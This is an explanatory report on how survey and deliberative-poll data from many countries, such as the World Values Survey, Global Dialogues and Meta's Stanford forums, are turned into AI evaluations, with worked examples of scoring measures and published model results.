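# Turning public deliberation and survey data from many countries into AI model leaderboards and evaluations

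## From public opinion to a model's score

An AI evaluation is a repeatable test that scores an AI model, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores on one or more evaluations. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many familiar evaluations set problems with an agreed answer, in mathematics or programming for instance, and are graded by checking whether the model got them right. Since 2023, several companies, universities and non-profit groups have built evaluations that use public opinion as the standard instead. They ask people, often in dozens of countries, what they value and how AI should behave, then turn the replies into a test.

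Public opinion data comes mainly from surveys and deliberations. In a survey, many people answer the same fixed questions on the spot. The World Values Survey, one of the largest, has completed seven waves, or rounds, in more than 100 countries since 1981, mostly through face-to-face interviews, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). In a deliberation, people hear information and other views before giving their judgement. The best-known form is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes how organisers poll a random, representative sample, hand out balanced briefing material, seat people in small discussion groups, let them question competing experts, and then poll them again.

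The choice between a survey and a deliberative poll matters a good deal for a subject like AI, because many survey respondents will be asked about matters they have never considered. A deliberative poll shows what people would think if they had considered them, but the wider public does not yet hold that opinion.

### Why anyone would ask the public

The running example here is the question "How acceptable is it to form an emotional bond with AI Chatbots?" from *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that gathers public views on AI. No expert can look up the answer, but such questions still belong in testing because a chatbot cannot avoid them. When a lonely user writes that the chatbot has become a close friend, a warm reply implies one view of such bonds, a gentle warning implies another, and changing the subject is also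 a response.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes people who judge such replies as weighing neutrality against guidance, or empathy against directness. They are not marking the replies right or wrong. OpenAI had explained why it was consulting the public a few months earlier in *Collective alignment* (2025), which starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It adds that "the defaults of a model are powerful", since they shape what people get when they don't ask for anything special.

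Values also enter a model without anybody choosing them. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to a model built by their employer, Anthropic. The company had trained it mostly on English text and on feedback mostly from North Americans. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even though its training included principles meant to encourage perspectives from outside the United States.

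Three years later, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) still found this tilt. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, they compared ten current models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey and found that the models more closely matched the values of people who were richer, better educated or from more Western countries. They questioned the models only in English, which may account for part of the gap.

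Jessica Dai, who ran a workshop on public feedback for AI in August 2026, makes the political case for building evaluations from that feedback. She argues that the public has important things to say about its experience of AI, but decision-makers seldom listen. Evaluations do influence decisions, in her view, so ones built from public feedback could bring the public's concerns to people who would otherwise miss them. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, treats this as a hope with many open problems. The argument depends heavily on evaluations influencing decisions, because a ranking has no effect if no developer or government consults it.

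### The stages

Turning public opinion into a model's score takes six stages: recruiting people, eliciting their judgements, converting these into a test, scoring models on it, combining the scores, and publishing the result. Not every project completes all six. OpenAI's 2025 study, for example, ended with edits to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave.

How a project recruits people determines whose opinions it counts. Dai distinguishes a chatbot's users, paid study participants, and anyone who chooses to file a report, and each group would give a different "public" for the question about emotional bonds. Many projects use an online panel, a pool of people who have registered with a company to take internet surveys for pay. This is quick and cheap but leaves out people who are offline. Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's recurring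 exercise, also recruits online. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) reports that each wave of Global Dialogues has about 1,000 people across 50 to 70 countries, which works out to an average of 14 to 20 people per country.

Eliciting means asking people the question. Small decisions matter here, such as which language to use, which answer options to offer, and whether people hear arguments first. A multiple-choice question produces an answer distribution, which is the share of a group that chose each answer. Other projects collect people's rankings of chatbot replies, or their own statements of what a good reply would do.

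At the conversion stage, organisers decide what to test the model on and what counts as doing well. They have more freedom here than at any other stage, because one table of percentages, such as the one on emotional bonds, can support several tests that measure different things.

Scoring also involves many choices. Wightman and colleagues put each question to each model 20 times and kept the most common answer. Some models often declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer about 21% of the time, compared with under 1% for Mistral's large model. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight that at least one model never answered. Several of these were on controversial topics, so the comparison left out some of the questions where values differ most. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into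 evals* adds that the phrasing of a prompt, or even the way its options are numbered, can shift results substantially.

The next step is to combine scores across questions, countries and groups. Counting every country equally gives Iceland as much weight as Germany, while counting every person equally makes the outcome depend mostly on the largest countries. Wightman and colleagues left out population weights so that populous countries would not drive their findings. Another team could justify including the weights and get different numbers.

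Publishing the scores lets buyers, regulators and developers use them. The Collective Intelligence Project wants the process to continue as a loop. In *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, public input leads to shared norms, norms to evaluations, and evaluations to changes in model behaviour, after which the organisers ask the public again. Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. If the recruiters never reached the villages, a model can earn a perfect score even though no villagers were consulted, and readers won't be able to tell from the published ranking.

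### One question, four tests

Researchers have developed four kinds of test from material of this sort. Applied to the question about emotional bonds, they would run as follows.

- Resemblance: put the question to the model as though it were a respondent, and compare its answers with those of a country's people.
- Prediction: describe a group to the model and have it estimate what share of that group chose each answer.
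- Criteria: have a user tell the model about such a bond, and check the reply against statements, written or endorsed by members of the public, of what a good reply does.
- Influence: let people discuss the question with the model, and compare the change in their opinions with the change that a deliberative poll produced.

The Collective Intelligence Project proposed using its question about chatbots in a prediction test. In its example, the model is told that 70% of a group of urban American women aged 18 to 25 found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and that 40% were neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must then predict what percentage of the group chose each possible answer to the chatbot question, and the organisers compare its predictions with the real participants' answers.

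A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose that in one country 20% of people call the bond acceptable, 30% are neutral and 50% call it unacceptable. A model that always answers "acceptable" when asked for its own view matches this public's views poorly. But if the same model forecasts 20%, 30% and 50% when asked how the country would answer, its prediction is perfect. Neither result is strong evidence of how the model would reply to a lonely user, or of which way an hour's conversation with it would push someone's opinion.

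Durmus and colleagues found an example of the split. By default, their model's answers were closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. When they asked it how someone from Russia would respond, its answers across the whole set of questions became closest to those of Russians, but on single questions they could still be badly wrong. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that option 0.8% of the time when it answered for itself and 73.9% of the time when it answered as a Russian, an overestimate that looks a lot like a stereotype.

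The criteria test can differ from resemblance just as sharply. When asked about unmarried sex on its own, the model answered that it depends on the situation and that an AI system has no personal beliefs on such things. Hardly any survey respondents answer that way, so the reply adds little to a resemblance score. But for a question on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants in OpenAI's study asked for a neutral tone without praise or condemnation, and an evasive answer does well on that kind of criterion.

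In an experiment with 4,088 Americans, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with six models tended to move opinions in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the conversations did not. Readers told that a model "represents the public" therefore need to know which test it passed and on which measure.

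### Whose values, and how much they vary

For these tests, national values are the distribution of value judgements among a country's people, not the government's stated positions. A ministry may condemn AI companions that many citizens use, or promote them to a sceptical population, so a test built from laws and official speeches would measure a model's agreement with the government.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of participants trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But the Project's review of 2025 gives 58% as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives, while Zarinah Agnew, the Project's research director, puts the share who said this of their government representatives at 37%. Different survey rounds or the word "local" might explain the 21-point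 gap between two such similar statements. A test that used either number as its standard would have the same ambiguity.

A national average can also hide disagreement within a country. On a five-point scale, two countries could have the same average answer to the question about emotional bonds even if everyone in the first picks the neutral midpoint, while the second is split evenly between "completely acceptable" and "completely unacceptable". A model that answers "neutral" would match everyone in the first country and no one in the second.

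Real survey results are rarely this tidy, but the effect is easy to find in them. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among Americans, whose opinions the model generally resembled, 41.2% had chosen the economy. The model reflected the majority view but gave almost no weight to the minority's. The researchers acknowledge that treating a country as a single unit ignores the variation within it, and call this a necessary simplification.

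Scholars disagree about how much the simplification leaves out. Some hold that people's values differ far more within countries than between them, while others defend the nation as a strong cultural unit. In the European data of Wightman and colleagues, country explained about as much of the variation in how well the models matched individual people as 15 social and demographic traits combined, including education, income and religion. Country and traits together explained considerably more than either alone, so a test that compares only nations or only social groups misses some of the variation.

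To address this, some evaluations use segments, which are groups defined by several demographic traits at once, such as urban women aged 18 to 25 in one country. This leaves fewer respondents in each group, and samples can be too small even for whole regions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that agreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. The survey reached around 1,058 people in 70 countries, so the Central Asian figure probably rests on a few dozen people at most.

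### From benchmarks to standing programmes

This line of work began in March 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues), which used public opinion polls to compare models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Three months later, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. Meanwhile, developers were testing ways to involve the public in decisions about model behaviour. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for a grant programme on democratic methods. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a full process for gathering principles from the public and training a model on them.

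By 2025 some of these experiments had become regular programmes. The Collective Intelligence Project ended the pilot phase of Global Dialogues that February and ran six rounds during the year. It also runs Weval, an open platform where outside groups build their own evaluations. In August OpenAI reported on its consultation of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, and in January 2026 it released scoring criteria drawn from the same participants. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which conducts deliberative polls, brought Meta, Microsoft and four other companies into a joint forum on AI agents in November 2025, with a sample of 503 people from India and the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project wants several governments and AI laboratories to use Global Dialogues and Weval as a permanent pipeline by 2027, with the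 results helping them decide which models to release or buy.

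## How multi-country dialogues and deliberative polls collect judgements

Global Dialogues participants spend about half an hour typing answers and voting on each other's answers. In the deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2023, participants spent a weekend studying briefing material, talking in small groups over video and questioning experts. Both exercises produce percentages that an evaluation can use as its standard, though some of the Global Dialogues percentages are partly predictions from a statistical model.

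### Recruiting for Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project recruits its participants through Prolific, which runs an online panel. Each region has a quota proportional to its population, according to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's own website. If 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the places go to Southeast Asian countries.

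In regions where Prolific has many panel members, it also balances the sample by country and sex. In regions with few, places are first come, first served, so people from the countries that respond fastest can fill the region's quota. When a group fills slowly, Prolific's staff reopen the study for that group or message panel members directly.

Banks calls the resulting sample "genuinely globally representative". *The Global Representativeness Index*, a paper from the Project itself, uses the more modest term "online purposive sampling". This means the organisers decide what kinds of people they want and look for them among those already online. A probability sample, by contrast, gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection. The first seven waves each had between 971 and 1,280 participants, from roughly 55 to 65 countries.

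### What happens in a session

The sessions run on Remesh, a commercial platform for what its makers call collective dialogues. A moderator can send participants a message to read, a closed survey question, or an open prompt, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which covers a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders on the same platform. After an open prompt, participants answer in their own words and then vote on other people's answers. They either say whether they agree with a single answer (an agreement vote) or pick the one they prefer from two (a pair-choice vote). *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) reports that Remesh asks for equal numbers of the two kinds of vote and picks at random which answers each person sees.

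Suppose the prompt is "When, if ever, is an emotional bond with a chatbot acceptable?" A woman in Mexico might write that it is fine for people who live alone, and a man in Egypt might then vote on her answer in Arabic. The Project prepares its questions in seven languages, using machine translation and human adaptation, and Remesh translates the typed answers as they come in. People in different countries can therefore judge each other's answers, which isn't possible with separate national surveys. But if the translation makes the woman's answer sound warmer or colder than she meant, the man's vote partly reflects the translation.

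According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, each wave combines questions repeated in every round, scenarios on current topics, and questions from partners such as AI companies and governments. Banks says it takes one to two weeks to go from question design to first results. The Project releases the data for anyone to use, and in 2025 it ran the Global Dialogues Challenge, a competition to see what people would build with it.

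Several of the later tests can use this data. Closed questions show how each group's answers are distributed, which suits a resemblance test or a prediction test like the Project's own. Open prompts collect statements in people's own words, each with a level of agreement, and organisers can turn these into criteria for judging a chatbot's replies.

### Estimating agreement from partial votes

A thousand people produce about a thousand answers to an open prompt, and nobody can vote on them all. If each person votes on ten, they cast 10,000 of a possible million votes, so 99% are missing. Each answer gets about ten votes, and if seven of those ten people agree with it, the share of the whole group that agrees could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

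Remesh predicts how each participant would have voted on the answers they didn't see. Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system* therefore defines the platform's "percent agree" score as an estimate of the share of participants who would agree with an answer.

*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (2023) describes the statistical model behind this kind of estimate. The model assigns a number *u* to each pairing of a person with an answer, and the chance that the person agrees is 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). When *u* is 0 the chance is 50%, and when *u* is 2 it is about 88%. In the simplest version, *u* depends only on the answer, so everyone is equally likely to agree with a given answer. A more realistic version lets people differ, but only along a few hidden dimensions learned from the votes.

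One such dimension might run from people who favour chatbot companions to people who are wary of them. If a participant has agreed with two favourable answers and rejected a wary one, the model places him towards the favourable end and uses that position to predict his other votes. Pair-choice votes add detail because they show which of two answers he prefers, even when he would accept both. Remesh's current model also uses a language model to compare what the answers mean, so when an answer has few votes, it can draw on the votes for similar answers that have more.

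Remesh calculates a group's level of agreement with an answer by combining the votes its members cast with the votes it predicted for them. This can work well for the full thousand participants, but national groups are much smaller. With ten votes per person, there is about an 86% chance that nobody in a country with 15 participants voted on a given answer. The country's percentage would then be predicted entirely from how its participants voted on other answers and how people elsewhere voted on this one. Using such a figure to grade language models would also be partly circular, since a language model helped to produce it. Closed questions avoid the problem because they need no predicted votes.

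Researchers have treated the predicted votes with some caution. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* describes the uncertainty of the predictions as a separate challenge, because the software has to calculate it during a live session. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that fitting hidden dimensions, as Remesh and related systems such as X's fact-checking feature Community Notes do, can show polarisation where the votes contain none. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for picking representative opinions. It first used Remesh data, then repeated its experiments on a dataset with no missing votes to check that its findings did not depend on the predictions.

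### What Global Dialogues has found

Many of the Project's headline findings are about trust. Agnew reports that 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots, compared with 44.2% for faith and community leaders and 34.6% for AI companies, so many participants trusted chatbots but not the companies that make them. In the sixth wave, participants trusted family doctors most and chatbots second most, and they trusted social media platforms, elected representatives and civil servants least.

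Nearly half of participants used AI for emotional support at least weekly. Nearly one in five thought a romantic relationship with an AI was acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider one themselves if the technology were advanced enough. About 36% had at some point found an AI seemingly conscious or genuinely understanding. Agnew generalises some of these results to "people across the planet", which goes too far for a sample drawn from an internet panel.

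The sixth wave dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money for a user. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten participants preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when the AI makes a mistake. About a third of participants in Asia trusted AI companies and fewer trusted their governments, while participants in Europe tended to trust public institutions more than AI companies.

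Among urban participants, 53% used AI daily, compared with 38% of rural participants. The rural participants had all signed up to an online panel, so daily use among rural people in general is probably lower.

### How a deliberative poll works

Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberative polls have often changed average opinion substantially and increased participants' knowledge. Some also brought political opponents closer together, mainly on complex policy questions and less on matters tied to identity.

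Meta's 2023 forum is a good example of the method. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in a control group. 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many users of its products.

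Participants received background material, vetted by an advisory committee, on 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against each. They then talked over video in small groups (eight to ten people, according to Meta). Software, rather than a human moderator, ran the queue to speak, prompted people who had been silent, and stepped in when someone was uncivil. It also helped each group write questions for panels of experts with competing views. Small-group discussions alternated with expert sessions over the weekend, and afterwards participants answered the survey again.

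The control group answered both surveys but joined no discussions. Opinions can change between surveys for reasons other than deliberation, such as a news story or having already answered the questions once, so researchers subtract the change among controls from the change among participants. If support for a proposal falls by 14 points among participants and by 2 among controls, they attribute 12 points of the fall to deliberation.

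*Beyond Polarization* (2026), which reanalyses three Stanford polls including this one, explains that the organisers chose the control group at random. Both groups were drawn from people who had expressed interest, so they were comparable at the start. But only 39% of those invited to deliberate ended up in the final group, compared with 74% of the controls, who only had to fill in another survey. People willing to give up a weekend may respond to discussion differently from people who aren't. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't fully correct for a difference in enthusiasm. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT less than a year after its release, which suggests they were unusually interested in technology. Chang and colleagues say that the results generalise to each country's population, but this recruitment can't guarantee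 that.

### What the 2023 forum found

The organisers ran the event as four separate deliberations, each in a different language, so Brazilian and German participants did not talk to each other. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with each statement before and after deliberating. The figures are not adjusted for changes in the control group.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
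|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| People will feel less lonely with AI chatbots | 48.4 → 48.5 | 31.3 → 38.9 | 43.6 → 54.2 | 39.9 → 45.6 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
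| Chatbots should use data such as online activity to personalise interactions | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| Chatbots should draw on the user's national organisations, regardless of their human rights records | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |

After a weekend of discussion, support in all four countries fell for using past conversations without users' knowledge and rose for using them when users would know and could delete the record. The countries differed far more over the use of online activity. Brazilians were about twice as likely as Germans to accept it for personalisation, and the discussion narrowed the gap only from 37 points to 33. An average across the four countries would describe neither Brazil nor Germany well.

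Some of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. Before deliberating, 63.2% of German participants agreed that chatbots meant for information should be predictable rather than edgy, and afterwards 75.0% did. Over the same weekend, "don't know" answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, while disagreement hardly changed. Most of the apparent rise in support could therefore have come from people forming a view for the first time.

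A poll like this gives test builders two sets of answers to choose from as a standard, one from before deliberation and one from after. In Spain, 21.6% of participants at first wanted chatbots to remind users with every reply that they are talking to a machine, and about 6% did after deliberating. A resemblance test could use the first figure, which is closer to current public opinion, or the second, which is closer to informed opinion, and some models would score differently on each. For an influence test such as *DeliberationBench*, the change between the two figures is the useful quantity.

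### Later forums and the 2025 poll on AI agents

A year later, Stanford and Meta used the method in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The forum had 887 participants, an average of about 177 per country. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033 people and treats the forum as five independent deliberations.

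The November 2025 forum on AI agents had 503 participants from India and the United States. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the briefing material. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to get the user's approval before completing an action.

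According to Meta, participants also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it rather than inferring the user's norms from their location or language. A developer could turn this directly into a criterion that an agent should ask about cultural norms, rather than guess, when they affect a task.

Participants in the sixth wave of Global Dialogues reached a similar conclusion about permission, with far less discussion and across many more countries. But the two results are not fully independent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the organisation developed that wave in close partnership with the forum, so the organisers may have framed the issues in similar ways.

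The public summaries of the 2025 forum give shared findings and no percentages for either country. Such summaries can omit differences between countries. For example, Stanford and Meta asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about AI-powered wearable devices, such as smart glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that people in both countries strongly supported user control over data collection. But Americans consistently wanted individuals to decide how people use the devices, while Indians slightly preferred government to set the rules for public spaces and also gave it a significant role in workplaces and schools. A test based only on the shared finding would omit this disagreement over who sets the rules.

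### How much deliberation Global Dialogues contains

The Collective Intelligence Project describes the results of Global Dialogues as "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". Participants see other people's views, but the exchange is limited compared with a deliberative poll. An open prompt takes a few minutes, so half an hour allows perhaps ten. People write their answer before they see anyone else's, so the discussion of a prompt can't inform the answers to it. They can vote on other participants' opinions, but they can't ask for the reasons behind them or question an expert.

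Participants may not even learn what the group thought. In a live session on Remesh, they see how many others agreed with them and a representative selection of answers. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that when people take part at different times, they vote on earlier answers but see neither the level of agreement nor the selection. Banks describes Global Dialogues as live, but also says that one live conversation is limited to 1,000 people, and six of the first seven waves were larger than that. At least some waves must have needed more than one session, and participants in any session that was not live would have missed this feedback.

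The platform can support more deliberation than this. *Democratic Policy Development* describes a process in which participants first learned about an issue, then answered prompts, evaluated each other's responses and reflected on representative ones. A Global Dialogue could similarly include a longer briefing, which would lengthen the session.

The two designs differ most in measurement. A deliberative poll asks the same people the same questions before and after they deliberate, and compares them with a control group. The published accounts of Global Dialogues describe no such comparison, so it is unclear whether the exchange changed anyone's mind. The Project did not plan to start following the same people over time until 2026. For a test builder, the closed questions are best treated as ordinary survey answers, and the open prompts as a survey in which people also rate each other's comments.

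Global Dialogues covers far more countries than Stanford's deliberations, runs about every two months, and lets participants raise points the organisers had not thought of. It also lets people in different countries react to each other, which Stanford's separate national deliberations did not.

### Checking a percentage before it becomes a standard

The Project's figures of 37% and 58% for people who think AI could decide better than their representatives still need an explanation. Two more published figures help:

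| Figure | What it describes | Wave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | AI could decide better than "government representatives" | Not named | Agnew |
| 38% | AI could decide better than elected representatives | Sixth | Collective Intelligence Project, on AI agents |
| 58% | AI could decide better than "local elected representatives" | Not named | Collective Intelligence Project, review of 2025 |
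| 58% | Trust in AI chatbots, against 30% for elected representatives | One or more of the first three | Banks |

According to a footnote to the sixth-wave figure, the finding "has held steady in each of our Global Dialogue rounds". If so, a different wave can't explain the 58%. The word "local" might explain it if people think much less of their local councillors than of national politicians, but 20 points is a large difference for one word to make.

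A mix-up with the trust question seems more likely. Banks gives two separate results, 58% trust in chatbots and 30% trust in elected representatives. The Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says instead that 58% trust chatbots *more than* their representatives. If each person either trusts or doesn't trust each of the two, the share who trust chatbots but not representatives could be as low as 28%, if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts chatbots, and reaches 58% only if nobody trusts both. "Trust more" could then easily have been reworded as "could make better decisions". The Project has not confirmed this explanation, and until it publishes the exact question behind the 58%, a test should use the 37% or 38%.

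Participants in Agnew's study also rated how convincing various behaviours would be as signs that an AI is conscious. Agnew says that learning and adapting over time "scored highest", at 54.3%, but puts spontaneous questions second, at 58.3%. At least one of the numbers or the ranking must be wrong, so test builders would also need to check this result before using it.

The participant totals do not match either. In its review of 2025, the Project counts over 10,000 participants in that year's six dialogues. *The Global Representativeness Index* lists 1,280, 1,105, 971, 1,050, 1,057 and 1,037 participants for the first six waves, a total of 6,500. Adding the 1,022 participants in the seventh wave brings the total to only 7,522.

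The Project does not break down the larger number, which may include people who started but did not finish, people whose answers the Project removed, or participants in its other exercises. For anything that depends on sample size, 6,500 is the safer total for the first six waves. This total counts people once for each wave they joined, so the number of different people is lower if anyone joined more than one.

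## Comparing a model's answers with those of national populations

The oldest way to build a test from survey percentages that organisers trust is to ask a model the same questions and measure how closely its answers match each country's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave questionnaires to language models. Those that compared the models' answers with people's used at least eight different measures between them. Both the choice of measure and the way researchers get an answer from the model affect the results.

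### From answers to a similarity score

A country's answer distribution comes from counting how many respondents chose each option. A model is a single respondent, so researchers need another way to get percentages from it. Some read the probability that the model assigns to each option before it generates any text. Others ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write the percentages itself.

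Suppose the question about emotional bonds with chatbots has only two options. The model gives 70% to "acceptable" and 30% to "unacceptable", while a country's people split 40% to 60%. A common way to compare the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*i*) log₂[*P*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*i*) log₂[*Q*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)]

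Here *P*(*i*) is the model's share for option *i*, *Q*(*i*) is the country's share, and *M*(*i*) is the average of the two. In the example, the averages are 55% and 45%. The model's sum is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45), or about 0.068, and the country's is about 0.065. The average of these two sums is the divergence, 0.067. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.258, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.74.

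Scores range from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same pair would score 0.785, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same base.

This formula ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country picks "completely unacceptable", the last point on a five-point scale. A model that always picks the fourth point and a model that always picks "completely acceptable", the first point, both score 0. The Wasserstein distance takes order into account by measuring how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing this distance by four, the maximum, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the first model a score of 0.75 and the second a score of 0.

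Wasserstein scores tend to look high. If a country's answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over four options, a model that spreads its answers evenly still scores 0.83.

### GlobalOpinionQA

For GlobalOpinionQA (2023), Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare a model's answers with those of each country, and averaged the similarity over all the questions that people in the country had answered. The dataset has 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, so the overall score depends mostly on Pew's topics, such as politics, media, technology and religion.

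They put the questions to Anthropic's model in three ways:

- as written, in English
- in English, with the added line "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", for six countries
- in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, with no country named

The study found that the model's default answers leaned Western and that naming a country in the prompt shifted them, sometimes in stereotyped ways. Changing only the prompt's language did not make the answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians.

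One question was whether people should be able to make statements calling for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent such statements. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model said the government should be able to prevent them, as 57% of Turkish respondents had. When they asked in Turkish, it said people should be able to make them and called free speech a fundamental human right.

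These results describe a single model from 2023, and the method had a weakness that later researchers tried to fix. Durmus and colleagues noted that training a model on human feedback tends to concentrate its probabilities on one option. This lowers the model's similarity to any country where opinion is divided.

### What newer models do on the World Values Survey

The most recent wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, has become the usual standard for comparing a model's answers with those of national populations. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the wave had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries and attributes the survey's popularity partly to its nationally representative sampling.

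Researchers drop survey questions that make no sense for a model, such as those about its health or income. *Measuring the Machine* describes a benchmark that also drops questions on which countries hardly differ. Dropping the latter makes the test more sensitive, but also makes countries look further apart than they would on the full survey.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models' answers to 144 of the questions with those of 66 countries. They asked the models to write out a percentage for each option and scored the answers with the Wasserstein measure. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China. It scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.786 against Egypt.

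Simply averaging the human answers gave a better match than DeepSeek-R1 did for most countries, so a score like 0.86 leaves a good deal of room for improvement.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how much naming a country in the prompt helps a model match the answers of people there. Four models answered 101 questions under 13 combinations of language and country, picking one option each time. The baseline was each model's answers in English with no country mentioned. The table shows how much closer to the human answers each kind of prompt brought the model, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Negative numbers mean the model moved further away.

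| Model | Asked in the local language, no country named | User says "I am from [country]" | Model told to answer as if from the country | Model asked how someone from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

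The models started at a distance of roughly 0.31 to 0.37, so even the best prompt reduced it by only about a fifth. Gemini had the largest gain but gave usable answers to 79% of the questions under that prompt, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

Prompting helped most for countries whose values differ visibly from those of English-speaking countries, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, it helped GPT-5.4 only slightly and made Qwen's answers worse. Answers about religion improved most. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The models seem to capture roughly how countries differ, which is enough to predict answers about the importance of God but not about confidence in the courts or the press.

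### Whether the language of the question matters

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about asking questions in a country's own language. Across eight languages and ten countries, doing so improved the match with the population's answers in over 82% of 240 cases. Averaged over their eight models, the score for China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Asking in English but telling the model to answer as a Chinese person gave almost the same score, 0.836, and combining that instruction with a question in Chinese gave 0.859. Germany's scores followed the same pattern.

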